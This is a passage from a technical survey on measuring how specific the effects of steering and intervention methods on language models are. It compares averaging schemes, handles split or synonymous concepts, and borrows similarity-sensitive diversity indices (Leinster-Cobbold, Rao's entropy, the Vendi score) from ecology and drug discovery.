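The researcher then makes the same replacement while the model reads "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French. The isolation score is the percentage of such tests in which the answer stays the same, averaged over all the other attributes. RAVEL's overall score is the ordinary average of cause and isolation. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses the same average.

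An intervention that does nothing averages about 50, because its cause score is 0 and its isolation score is close to 100. The isolation score is that high because Huang and colleagues generally use only prompts that the model already answers correctly. They tested eight approaches in Llama2-7B on things not used in training. The best scored 60.1, and four scored less than an intervention that does nothing, including sparse autoencoders at 48.6.

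One example comes from *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a method in which a second network, the hypernetwork, takes a description of an attribute and selects where to intervene. Sun and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. Except in the last row, the first three columns show scores from their paper. The geometric and harmonic means are calculated from those columns.

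| Version | Cause | Isolation | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.8 | 93.9 | 82.4 | 81.5 | 80.7 |
| Without the learned subspace | 0.8 | 97.4 | 49.1 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Without the hypernetwork | 15.1 | 46.9 | 31.0 | 26.6 | 22.8 |
| No intervention | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |

The version without the learned subspace almost never changes the target, yet its average is well above that of the version without the hypernetwork. The geometric mean, √(cause × isolation), and the harmonic mean, which Canby and colleagues use, both reverse this order. Both are zero when either score is zero, but the harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score than the geometric mean does.

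*AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, uses the harmonic mean of three ratings for this reason. A judge model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. If the ratings are 0, 2 and 2, the ordinary average is 1.33 but the harmonic mean is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same formula. However, none of the ratings measures changes in other concepts, so a response can get full marks even if the steering vector also made it ruder.

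A better mean doesn't fix the isolation score itself, which can hide serious damage to a single attribute, as Canby and colleagues' selectivity score can. Some attributes may be impossible to separate. Huang and colleagues found that it was hard to separate country from language and latitude from longitude with any of the five supervised methods they tried.

Subtracting side effects from the target effect avoids rewarding an intervention that does nothing, but it has another weakness. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered answers to questions about climate policy towards one of four values, such as social justice. A judge model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose the one that put more emphasis on a given value. If steering makes no difference, the steered answer should win 50% of the time.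 The net steering effect is the steered answers' win rate for the target value minus their average win rate for the other three.

Pan and colleagues then made the vector orthogonal to the directions of the other values. This raised the net effect from about 6 to 14 percentage points. But the target's winning percentage rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%, while the average for the other values fell from 49.4% to 42.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the answers emphasize the other values less than unsteered answers did.

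Pan and colleagues treat anything at or below 50% as ideal. But for someone who wants the other values left unchanged, the adjusted vector has an average side effect of at least 7 points. The unadjusted vector's average side effect could be as small as 0.6 points, or larger, since increases and decreases may have cancelled out. Anyone who uses a difference score should first decide whether decreases count as side effects.

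*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) plots how well each steering method preserves the off-target probabilities against the probability it gives the target concept. Readers can then compare the methods' side effects at the same target probability, without choosing a formula to combine the two measurements into one score.

### The same problem in drug discovery

A drug usually binds to several proteins, and researchers measuring how selective drugs are had already run into the same problem. Wang, Pulkkinen and Aittokallio (2022), in *Target-specific compound selectivity for multi-target drug discovery and repurposing*, point out that common selectivity scores, including the Gini index and entropy, measure how narrow a drug's range of targets is, regardless of which proteins they are. A drug that binds strongly to a single protein scores well even if that protein has nothing to do with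 the disease.

Wang and colleagues split a drug's selectivity for a protein into absolute potency, which is how strongly the drug binds to that protein, and relative potency, which is how far this exceeds its binding to other proteins. Potency is on a logarithmic scale, so one extra unit means binding ten times as strongly. They used measurements of 72 drugs on 442 kinases, a family of enzymes that many cancer drugs block. CEP-701 binds to the kinase MEK1 more strongly than any other drug in the data, but it also binds strongly to other kinases. AZD-6244 is less potent against MEK1 but binds to it more strongly than to any other kinase tested, so they consider it more selective for MEK1.

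Relative potency has a global and a local version. The global version starts with the drug's potency against the target and subtracts its average potency against all the other proteins. The local version subtracts its average potency against only the five proteins closest in potency to the target, so that hundreds of weak side effects don't mask a few strong ones.

The drugs BI-2536 and GSK-461364A are both aimed at the kinase PLK1. On a log10 scale, BI-2536 has a potency of 9.72 against PLK1 and 9.09 against PLK2, so it binds to its target only about four times as strongly as to its next protein. GSK-461364A has a potency of 10.03 against PLK1 and 7.64 against its next protein, a difference of about 245 times. The partition index, an older score that measures the target's share of the total binding strength, is about 0.74 for BI-2536, which makes it look quite selective despite its small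 margin over PLK2.

Wang and colleagues look for drugs that no other drug beats on both absolute and relative potency, a set known as the Pareto front. This lets them choose between these drugs without averaging the two potencies. BI-2536 does not count as selective for PLK1 in their data, because GSK-461364A has higher absolute and relative potency against PLK1. Researchers could compare steering vectors for the same concept in this way, using the size of the effect on the target concept and its share of the total effect.

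## What happens when concepts are split, duplicated or nested

A concept list can have one entry for "dog" or four, such as "dog", "canine", "hound" and "domestic dog". The choice changes the target share and every concentration index, even though the intervention stays the same.

### Why concept lists have no natural level of detail

Biologists who study gut microbes face a similar problem. They have classified only a fraction of the species, so, as Leinster notes, they sort DNA sequences into species-like groups with "somewhat arbitrary clustering algorithms".

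Nobody chooses a sparse autoencoder's features by hand, but they still depend on the autoencoder's size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the features form a unique and complete list of indivisible parts. Earlier work had found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three in a larger autoencoder, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on GPT-2-small. Of the 1,536 features in one of them, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 features of a smaller one. The larger autoencoder therefore added new concepts, but it also contained many variants of old ones.

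Features can also merge. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder may learn six features, one for each colour and shape, while a large one learns nine combinations such as "blue square". Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one to break its features into parts. The "Einstein" feature decomposed into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the decomposition is rough. They conclude that no single autoencoder size gives the right list of features and advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task.

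Dorrell (2026) explains why splitting happens in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and the total activation of the features. Suppose "dog" and "labrador" have directions at right angles, and both activate at strength 1 on a text about labradors, for a total activation of 2. One feature pointing midway between them gives the same reconstruction at a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so a separate labrador feature that activates without "dog" has a lower penalty.

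Dorrell proves that an optimal autoencoder cannot contain a "labrador" feature that activates only when a "dog" feature does, unless the two have the same direction. The autoencoder can avoid this nesting by splitting, which gives each breed its own feature, or by absorption, in which the "dog" feature stops responding to labradors and comes to mean "dogs without a feature of their own". With enough features, one optimal solution has a separate feature for every data point. The proofs concern an idealized autoencoder, but Dorrell found no pair that violated the condition among 3,700 features of a real one.

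How much splitting occurs depends on the concept and the tool. *A is for Absorption* (2024) detects splitting by predicting a word's first letter from one feature and then from two. For "L", the second feature greatly improved the prediction, which indicates a split, but for "N" it made little difference. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, reduced splitting by penalizing features with similar directions for activating together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method that decomposes a model's parameters instead of its activations. This method used between 6,500 and 7,000 components however many were available, whereas the number used by the activation-based tools grew almost in proportion to the number available.

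A split is weak evidence that the model itself distinguishes the narrower concepts. Shi and colleagues give an example in which 1,000 randomly constructed features scored better on the training objective than the best pair of features, even though the data contained no broader and narrower concepts. They found no study showing that the split features reported in GPT-2-small have distinct causal roles.

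### An impossibility theorem

If the level of detail is arbitrary, an index that ignores it would be convenient. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025), in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, prove that no such index can also obey the transfer principle. They study wealth on digital platforms such as Bitcoin, where one person can hold money under several false identities, known as Sybils. They call a measure Sybil-proof if its value never changes when people divide their wealth among identities. Dividing wealth leaves the total unchanged, so someone with 10 coins can appear as two people with 9 and 1, but not as two people with 10 each.

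Splitting a concept can raise or lower an index. Suppose two people have 10 coins each and one of them splits the coins into 9 and 1, so that (10, 10) becomes (10, 9, 1). The Gini index rises from 0 to 0.30, while the Herfindahl index falls from 0.50 to 0.455. Yaish and colleagues use this example to argue that the split increases inequality under measures that satisfy the transfer principle. Their claim is too general, because the Herfindahl index also satisfies that principle and yet falls.

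Whether a split raises or lowers the score depends on how the index treats lists of different lengths. If the index ignores zeros, the split is a transfer to an empty place, so the score must fall. By contrast, an index that satisfies Cloning, scale invariance and the transfer principle gives every list of equal values the same minimum score, whatever its length, so any unequal list, including (10, 9, 1), must score higher.

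The proof of the theorem needs only one person, who holds all the wealth.

1. This person can appear as (0.9, 0.1) or as (0.5, 0.5).
2. A Sybil-proof measure must give both distributions the same value, because the same person is behind each.
3. Moving 0.4 from the larger holding to the smaller turns the first distribution into the second. By the transfer principle, the value must fall, which contradicts step 2.

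The contradiction arises even without exact equality, because the person could also appear as (0.6, 0.4), which must likewise score lower than (0.9, 0.1).

Yaish and colleagues also try a weaker requirement, that a measure be zero for equal distributions and positive for all others. This fails too. The unequal distribution (5, 10) becomes (5, 5, 5) when the richer person splits their wealth in half, so its value would have to be both positive and zero.

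A Sybil-proof measure can depend on total wealth but not on how it is divided, because any distribution could be one person's wealth held under several identities. If the measure is also scale-invariant, or stays the same when the whole population is copied, it must be a constant. Shares always add up to 1, so every Sybil-proof index of shares is a constant.

### What carries over to concept lists

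The theorem applies when new entries divide an effect between them. In that case, no index that uses only the shares can both obey the transfer principle and stay the same however finely a researcher divides the list. Suppose a readout adds up changes in word probabilities, and a researcher separates the words for puppies from the words for adult dogs. If all the probabilities rise, the two new effects add up to the old one. Split features may come close to dividing an effect in this way. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as replacing a broad feature with narrower ones that together cover the same cases and hardly overlap.

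However, the theorem assumes an observer who cannot tell which identities belong to the same person. A researcher can usually tell from the entries' names which ones belong together. If the dog vector's share of 0.60 becomes 0.45 for adult dogs and 0.15 for puppies, the researcher can count both as the target and still get 0.60. Splitting the target this way therefore leaves its share unchanged, but splitting "wolf" in two raises the effective number of off-target concepts. The theorem does not apply to similarity-sensitive indices, because they use information about how closely the entries are related.

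Synonyms, by contrast, break the assumption of a fixed total. Four probes for "dog", "canine", "hound" and "domestic dog" may each record the whole effect. Similarly, the judge that Ong and colleagues used scored each of the 67 behaviours separately, so a larger change in one did not require a smaller change in another. With such readouts, adding a synonym increases the total measured effect.

### Double counting

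Suppose a dog vector changes "dog" and "finance" by 1.0 each, so that each has a share of 0.50. The researcher then adds three synonyms of "dog" to the list, which also change by 1.0 each. All five entries now have a share of 0.20. If the researcher adds up the shares of "dog" and its synonyms, "dog" gets 0.80 and "finance" gets 0.20.

| Calculation | Target share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
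| One entry for "dog" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Four entries, kept separate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Four entries, shares added afterwards | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Adding up the shares doesn't fix the problem, because the synonyms have already inflated the total. Listing the target k times and then adding its shares multiplies the target-to-rest ratio by k. For the dog vector in the original table, listing "dog" four times would raise the ratio from 1.5 to 6 and the target share from 0.60 to 0.86. Anyone can improve a vector's score this way without changing the vector. Listing "finance" four times would instead reduce the share of "dog" from 0.50 to 0.20.

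This problem is well known in country rankings. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out that if two indicators with weights w₁ and w₂ measure the same thing, that thing has a weight of w₁ + w₂ in the ranking. Giving every indicator the same weight favours the topics with the most indicators.

Nested concepts also cause double counting. If a list contains both "animal" and "dog", a vector that only increases talk of dogs may raise both scores by 1.0, which gives it a target share of only 0.50. It is therefore better not to list a concept together with its subtypes.

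### Merging and weighting entries

The simplest way to handle synonyms is to merge them before calculating the shares. Whether to average or add their effects depends on what the entries measure. The next table shows the resulting share of "dog" when the true effects on "dog" and "finance" are equal.

| What each of the four "dog" entries records | Average the effects | Add the effects |
|---|---|---|
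| The whole effect (1.0 each) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| A quarter of the effect (0.25 each) | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The correct share is 0.50, so the researcher needs to average the readings if the entries are synonyms and add them if the entries are separate parts. A positive control can help tell which they are. The researcher adds varied text about dogs and compares the four readings with that of a single, broad "dog" entry. The entries are synonyms if each reading rises about as much as the broad one, and parts if the four increases only add up to the broad entry's increase.

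Deciding which entries to merge is harder. A common method is to merge or down-weight entries whose scores are highly correlated, but the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* warns against relying on correlation alone. In one dataset, the percentage of firms using the internet and the percentage with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet they arguably measure different aspects of how firms adopt technology.

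Correlated side effects are even weaker evidence that concepts are synonyms. In Ong and colleagues' results, one pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in steering effects, but the strongest pattern in the same behaviours' scores on unsteered text accounted for only 8.6 to 10.0%. The behaviours therefore moved together mainly because of the steering, and merging them on that basis would hide real side effects.

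For sparse autoencoder features, one can compare directions instead. Leask and colleagues counted one feature as a variant of another if their cosine was above 0.7 in GPT-2-small or 0.4 in Gemma 2, and chose both cutoffs by exploring the data. Any such cutoff also makes the score jump. With a cutoff of 0.7, two entries with a cosine of 0.69 count as two concepts, but a tiny change in either could make them count as one.

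Weighting avoids that jump by letting similar entries share their influence gradually. If entry j has an effect of size a_j and a weight w_j, its weighted share is

p_j = w_j a_j / Σ w_k a_k.

When there are four synonyms for "dog", weighting each by 1/8 and "finance" by 1/2 restores the correct share of 0.50 for each concept. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) examines how to set the weights when entries are only nearly the same. Its main application is benchmarks for AI models, where including several similar tasks would unfairly favour models that are good at them.

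Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that requiring a group of near-duplicates to always have the same total weight as a single entry leads to unfair results. Suppose "finance" is far from three dog entries, and two of those, "canine" and "canines", are much closer to each other than to "dog". The rule gives 1/2 to "finance", 1/4 to "dog" and 1/8 to each of the other two. If the three dog entries were equally far apart, each would get 1/6. This difference persists even when all three are almost identical, so a tiny shift in their positions can change the weight of "dog" from 1/4 to 1/6.

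Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore relax the rule. They require that very similar entries get similar weights, that small shifts change the weights only slightly, and that a new near-duplicate hardly affects the weights of distant entries. They draw a ball of radius r around every entry. Each covered point counts as one unit, divided equally among the entries whose balls cover it. An entry's weight is its fraction of the total units.

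For example, suppose "dog" is at 0 on a line, "wolf" is at 1 and "finance" is at 10. With a radius of 1, each ball is an interval of length 2. The intervals of "dog" and "wolf" overlap by 1, so the three intervals together cover a length of 5. "Dog" gets 1 from the part it covers alone and 0.5 from half of its overlap with "wolf", so its weight is 1.5/5, or 0.30.

| Radius | "dog" | "wolf" | "finance" |
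|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

"Dog" and "wolf" count as two separate concepts when the radius is small, but as little more than one when it is large. The researcher has to choose the radius and the distance measure. Adding near-synonyms to the list still slightly increases a concept's combined weight. For example, if the list contains only "dog" and "finance" and the radius is 1, adding a near-synonym at a distance of 0.1 from "dog" raises the combined weight of the dog entries from 0.50 to 0.51. If all entries had equal weights, it would rise to 0.67.

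### Fixing the list and scoring at several levels

Choosing the list before seeing any results, as Ong and colleagues did, stops researchers from adding synonyms to improve a score. But synonyms already on the list can still distort comparisons, even when every intervention is scored on the same list. Suppose the list has four entries for "dog" and one for "finance". One vector targets "dog", another targets "finance", and each changes all five entries equally. Adding up the synonyms' shares gives the dog vector a target share of 0.80 and the finance vector 0.20, although the two are equally specific.

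Scoring at several levels of a hierarchy makes the level of detail explicit. The ten concepts in the dog table fall into three groups: animals (total share 0.83), people and behaviour (0.13), and school subjects (0.04). So 83% of the vector's effect falls on the right group, and 72% of that (0.60/0.83) falls on "dog". Another vector with the same target share of 0.60 might have no effect on other animals, with the remaining 0.40 falling on school subjects.

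Diversity can be divided up in a similar way. Reeve, Leinster and colleagues (2014), in *How to partition diversity*, give separate effective numbers for the diversity within communities, the diversity between them and the diversity of the whole. For groups that have no concepts in common, the numbers of order 1 multiply:

effective number of concepts = effective number of groups × average effective number within a group.

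For the dog vector, this gives 4.3 = 1.7 × 2.5. If the researcher divides "dog" into two breeds with shares of 0.30 each, the number within groups rises to 3.7 and the overall number to 6.5. The number of groups stays at 1.7 because the split happened inside one group. Splits within a group don't change this number, but it still depends on how the researcher drew the groups.

However, levels alone do not correct double counting, so the researcher has to average synonyms first. Otherwise, listing "dog" four times, with the whole effect recorded each time, would raise the animals' share from 0.83 to 0.94.

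A single "animal" readout may also differ from the total size of the effects on individual animals. The dog vector raised "wolf" by 0.40 and lowered "cat" by 0.40, and these changes could cancel in the combined score. Adding their absolute values counts both changes.

Some concepts do not fit into a hierarchy. "Blue square", for example, belongs under both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues found features in larger autoencoders that closely resembled several features in a smaller one. Putting "Einstein" only under "scientists" would make a side effect on "Germany" look unrelated to it, while putting it under both "scientists" and "Germany" would count its effect twice unless the researcher divided it between them.

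## Counting distant concepts as further apart: similarity-sensitive diversity

Suppose one vector changes only "dog" and "puppy", by equal amounts, and another changes only "dog" and "tax law", also by equal amounts. The Herfindahl index is 0.50 for both, although most people would expect a dog vector to increase talk of puppies and would be surprised if it increased talk of tax law. A third vector divides its effect equally among "dog", "puppy", "kennel", "leash" and "barking". Its index is only 0.20, so it looks far less specific than the vector that affects tax law. We call these three profiles the near pair, the distant pair and the close five.

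Ecologists had this problem too. Leinster and Cobbold point out in *Measuring diversity* that the usual indices give a community of six barnacle species as high a score as one of six species that have almost nothing in common. They extended the Hill numbers to account for how similar the species are, and their measure works for effect profiles with concepts in place of species and shares in place of relative abundances.

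### From similarities to an effective number

The calculation starts with a similarity matrix, Z, a table with a row and a column for every concept on the list. The entry Z_ij gives the similarity of concepts i and j, from 0 if they have nothing in common to 1 if they are identical. A researcher might take these values from people's ratings or from the directions of the concepts in the model. The example here uses invented values of 0.9 for any two of the dog-related concepts and 0.05 for "dog" and "tax law".

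The next step is to calculate how *ordinary* each concept is within the profile:

(Zp)_i = Σ_j Z_ij p_j.

The ordinariness of concept i is its average similarity to the affected concepts, weighted by each one's share of the intervention's effect. In the near pair, the ordinariness of "dog" is 1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. In the distant pair, it is 1 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.525. A concept with a tiny share can still be very ordinary if most of the effect fell on concepts like it.

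The reciprocal, 1/(Zp)_i, is large for concepts that are unlike the rest of the profile. The measure is an average of these reciprocals, with each concept weighted by its share. The plain Hill numbers average 1/p_i in the same way, and here too the order q sets the kind of average:

D_q^Z(p) = (Σ p_i (Zp)_i^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)).

The sum covers only the affected concepts. As with the Hill numbers, orders 1 and infinity are limits. These are the forms that researchers are most likely to need:

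| Order | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | exp(−Σ p_i ln (Zp)_i) | the geometric mean of the reciprocals |
| 2 | 1 / Σ_i Σ_j p_i Z_ij p_j | 1 divided by the average similarity of two randomly picked pieces of the effect |
| ∞ | 1 / (largest (Zp)_i) | 1 divided by the ordinariness of the most ordinary affected concept |

The three profiles now score as follows.

| Profile | Herfindahl index | Plain effective number | Ordinariness of each concept | Effective number with similarity |
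|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near pair | 0.50 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Distant pair | 0.50 | 2 | 0.525 | 1.90 |
| Close five | 0.20 | 5 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The distant pair now scores higher than the close five, reversing their earlier ranking. The five dog-related concepts count as little more than one, while "dog" and "tax law" still count as nearly two. The near pair has the lowest score of the three. Within each profile, all the affected concepts are equally ordinary, so the result is the same whichever kind of average the order q selects. For any two equally affected concepts with similarity z, Leinster gives the formula D = 2/(1 + z).

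The order matters when the shares are unequal, as they are for the dog vector that affects ten concepts. Suppose two concepts have a similarity of 0.5 if they belong to the same group (animals, people and behaviour, or school subjects) and 0 otherwise.

| Order | Plain Hill number | With similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| ∞ | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The same matrix distinguishes two vectors that any index based only on shares would score equally. Each vector has a share of 0.70 on "dog" and 0.10 on each of three other concepts. The effective number of order 2 is 1.32 if those three are "wolf", "cat" and "horse", and 1.89 if they are "French", "arithmetic" and "politeness". Without similarities, it is 1.92 for both.

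Real data can show the same kind of reversal. Leinster and Cobbold used published counts of six butterfly species in an Ecuadorian rainforest. When similarity is ignored, the treetops are more diverse than the layer beneath, with 3.7 effective species to 3.2 at order 2. But 72% of the butterflies in the treetops belonged to three species of a single genus, compared with 41% below. Giving species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5 reduces the effective numbers to 2.4 in the treetops and 2.8 below. Leinster and Cobbold admit they chose 0.5 arbitrarily, but ignoring similarity means choosing 0, which is just as arbitrary and less realistic.

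### Properties of the measure

If every similarity between different concepts is 0, the ordinariness of a concept is simply its share and the formula gives the plain Hill number. Any positive similarity adds something to that share:

(Zp)_i = p_i + Σ_{j≠i} Z_ij p_j ≥ p_i.

The more ordinary a concept is, the smaller the reciprocal of its ordinariness, and every kind of average falls or stays the same when its inputs get smaller. Ignoring similarity therefore raises the effective number or leaves it unchanged, so an intervention's effects look at least as diverse as they are. By the same reasoning, raising any entry of Z lowers the effective number or leaves it unchanged, a property called monotonicity.

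These guarantees depend on similarities lying between 0 and 1. If two equally affected concepts had a similarity of −0.2, their effective number would be 2/0.8 = 2.5, which is more than the number of concepts. Cosines between directions can be negative, so researchers have to convert them to this scale before using them.

Merging two identical concepts leaves the score unchanged, provided that they also have the same similarities to everything else. Each is as ordinary as the merged concept, so the average stays the same. Merging nearly identical concepts changes the score only slightly. Leinster and Cobbold give the example of three unrelated species with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Biologists then reclassify the third as two species with shares of 0.3 each. The plain Hill number of order infinity doubles from 1.67 to 3.33, but the similarity-sensitive version rises only to 1.75 if the two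 new species have a similarity of 0.9.

Yaish and colleagues proved that no index based on shares alone can do this and also obey the transfer principle. The similarity matrix supplies the missing information about which entries belong together, but it does not correct double counting. In the earlier example of "finance" and four entries for "dog", the measure treats the dog entries as one concept with a share of 0.80, which gives an effective number of 1.47 at order 2 instead of the correct 2. The researcher still has to average the synonyms before applying the measure.

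**Modularity and replication.** Suppose the concepts fall into groups and concepts in different groups have a similarity of 0. The overall score then depends only on each group's total share, w_g, and its own effective number, d_g. At order 2 the rule is

D = 1 / Σ (w_g² / d_g).

For the dog vector, the effective numbers within the three groups are 1.29, 1.51 and 1.33, and the groups' shares are 0.83, 0.13 and 0.04. The formula gives 1.83, which rounds to the value in the table above. A researcher can see how much each group contributes without returning to the individual concepts. If m unrelated groups have equal shares and the same effective number d, the whole profile scores m × d. For example, a vector that equally affects "dog", "puppy" and two tax concepts that are similarly close to each other scores 2 × 1.05 = 2.1.

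The measure does not obey the transfer principle, and it shouldn't. Take shares of 0.45 for "dog", 0.05 for "puppy" and 0.50 for "tax law", and move 0.20 from "tax law" to "puppy". The shares become more even, and the Herfindahl index falls from 0.455 to 0.355. But the two dog concepts now receive more of the effect, so the similarity-sensitive effective number of order 2 falls from 1.92 to 1.73. A transfer between equally unrelated concepts still raises the effective number.

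**Continuity.** Small changes in the similarities cause only small changes in the score. Small changes in the shares do too, except at orders 0 and infinity. An example from Leinster fits the concepts "blue", "square" and "blue square". Suppose "blue" and "square" have a similarity of 0 to each other and "blue square" has a similarity of 1 to both. If the effect is divided equally between "blue" and "square", the effective number is 2 at every order. If "blue square" then gets a share of 0.002, taken equally from the other two, its ordinariness is 1, so the effective number drops to 1 at order infinity but only to 1.99 at order 2. Since measured effects always contain some noise, order infinity is a risky choice for a profile in which some concepts overlap with many others.

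### How high the score can go

The similarities also limit how high the score can go. If no two concepts have a similarity below z, the ordinariness of every concept is at least z, so the effective number can't exceed 1/z however long the list is. With a minimum similarity of 0.8, even the least specific intervention scores at most 1.25. Willerton (2012), in *Spread*, proves an equivalent limit for equal shares. Leinster and Cobbold found a similarly narrow range when they used genetic similarities to compare gut microbes from a lean child and an overweight mother. The child's microbes were more diverse at every order, but all the values lay between 1.2 and 1.3. Differences of a few hundredths can be meaningful when the range is this narrow, so readers need to know the range to judge them.

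The exact maximum is usually lower than 1/z. For plain Hill numbers, the maximum is the length of the list, and equal shares give it. With similarities, equal shares usually give less than the maximum. On a list of "dog", "puppy" and "tax law", where "tax law" has a similarity of 0.05 to each of the dog concepts, equal shares give an effective number of 1.80 at order 2. The maximum is 1.95, with shares of about 0.26 for each dog concept and 0.49 for "tax law", which makes all three equally ordinary. Leinster proves that for any symmetric similarity matrix, a single set of shares gives the maximum at every order, and the maximum is the same at every order. A researcher can therefore publish one worst possible score for the whole list, so that readers can see that a score of 1.90 on this list is close to the worst possible, even though the list has three concepts.

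Chen and Grinfeld (2022), in *Decomposition of the Leinster-Cobbold Diversity Index*, describe a method by van Dam for measuring how much of a low score is due to similarity. It divides the score with similarities by the score without them. The ratio is 0.53 for the near pair, 0.95 for the distant pair and 0.22 for the close five. The score with similarities is then the number of concepts multiplied by a measure of how even the shares are and by this ratio.

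Chen and Grinfeld object that van Dam's measure of evenness ignores similarity, although the shares that make a community most diverse depend on how similar its species are. They compare the actual shares with both the most diverse shares and equal shares, and take a geometric mean. At high orders in the butterfly data, van Dam's method attributes the greater diversity below the treetops to more dissimilar dominant species, while Chen and Grinfeld's attributes it to a more even balance between them. The ratio is therefore a convenient way to describe how far the similarities lowered a score, but it doesn't isolate a cause.

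### Rao's quadratic entropy

An older measure asks how different two randomly picked pieces of the effect are on average. The statistician C. R. Rao proposed it in 1982, and ecologists call it quadratic entropy:

Q = Σ_i Σ_j p_i (1 − Z_ij) p_j.

It is 0.05 for the near pair, 0.475 for the distant pair and 0.08 for the close five. Since the average dissimilarity is 1 minus the average similarity, it has a simple link to the Leinster-Cobbold measure of order 2:

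D_2^Z = 1/(1 − Q).

For the distant pair, this gives 1/0.525 = 1.90. The two measures always rank profiles in the same order, and Q equals 1 minus the Herfindahl index when all concepts are unrelated. But Q is not an effective number. For n equally affected, unrelated concepts, it equals 1 − 1/n. Going from 10 concepts to 100 therefore raises Q only from 0.90 to 0.99, and a reader could easily mistake this tenfold loss of specificity for a small one.

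The link is useful in practice because researchers can estimate an average over pairs by sampling. A sparse autoencoder with 100,000 features has about five billion pairs. Instead of calculating every similarity, a researcher can pick pairs at random, choosing each feature with a probability equal to its share, and average their similarities. Chambon and Fraix-Burnet (2025), in *The Leinster-Cobbold Diversity Index as a Criterion for Sub-Clustering*, use the order-2 measure in this way to find which groups of galaxy spectra need further division. In one galaxy, a group that covered two regions lit by different physical processes was far more diverse than any other, except for a group of badly calibrated spectra.

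Average pairwise distance is nearly the same as Q with equal shares. It is also the most common way to measure the diversity of a collection of texts from their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared it with 20 other measures. They built collections of 10,000 items that differed in only one respect: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. Then they checked whether each measure changed in the right direction. Several measures did better than average pairwise distance in all three respects, and the distance between categories was the hardest for the measures to capture.

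That distance separates "puppy" from "tax law". However, Su and colleagues gave the measures only the embeddings, without category labels, whereas an effect profile already contains the concepts and their shares. Their result is a reason to test any similarity-sensitive score on profiles whose correct order is known, but not to reject average similarity for interventions.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022) object in *The Vendi Score* that diversity measures based on average similarity, including the Leinster-Cobbold measure, ignore correlations between the attributes of the items. Suppose two concepts have a similarity of 1 if they share both shape and colour, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. One intervention affects "blue square" and "red circle" equally. Another affects "blue square", "blue circle", "red square" and "red circle" equally. Every concept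 has an ordinariness of 0.5 in both cases, so the Leinster-Cobbold measure is 2 for both interventions, even though colour and shape always change together in the first case and vary independently in the second.

The Vendi score is 2.00 for the first intervention and 2.83 for the second. To calculate it, a researcher builds a matrix M from the similarities and the shares:

M_ij = √(p_i p_j) Z_ij.

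The next step is to find the eigenvalues of M, which show how much of the total lies along each of a set of independent directions. They add up to 1, like shares, and the Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_k ln λ_k).

For the near pair, M has 0.50 on the diagonal and 0.45 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, so most of the effect lies along what "dog" and "puppy" have in common, and a little lies along the difference between them. The Vendi score is 1.22. If all the concepts are unrelated, the eigenvalues equal the shares and the Vendi score equals the plain Hill number of order 1.

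Pasarkar and Dieng extended the score to other orders by putting the eigenvalues into Hill's formula in place of the shares. At order 2, the result is 1/Σ λ_k². The connection with the Leinster-Cobbold measure takes two steps:

1. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix equals the sum of its squared entries.
2. The squared entries of M are p_i p_j Z_ij².

Therefore

Vendi of order 2 = 1 / Σ_i Σ_j p_i Z_ij² p_j.

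At order 2, the Vendi score equals the Leinster-Cobbold measure with every similarity squared. Squaring makes any similarity between 0 and 1 smaller, so the Vendi score is always at least as high as the Leinster-Cobbold measure. A similarity of 0.9 in the Vendi score has the same effect as a similarity of 0.81 in the Leinster-Cobbold measure.

| Profile | Leinster-Cobbold, every order | Vendi, order 1 | Vendi, order 2 | Vendi, order ∞ |
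|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near pair | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Distant pair | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| Close five | 1.09 | 1.48 | 1.18 | 1.09 |

All the columns rank the profiles in the same order, but their values can differ a lot. At order 1, the five close concepts have a Vendi score of nearly 1.5 and a Leinster-Cobbold diversity of little more than 1. The columns for order infinity agree because the largest eigenvalue equals the concepts' ordinariness when all are equally ordinary.

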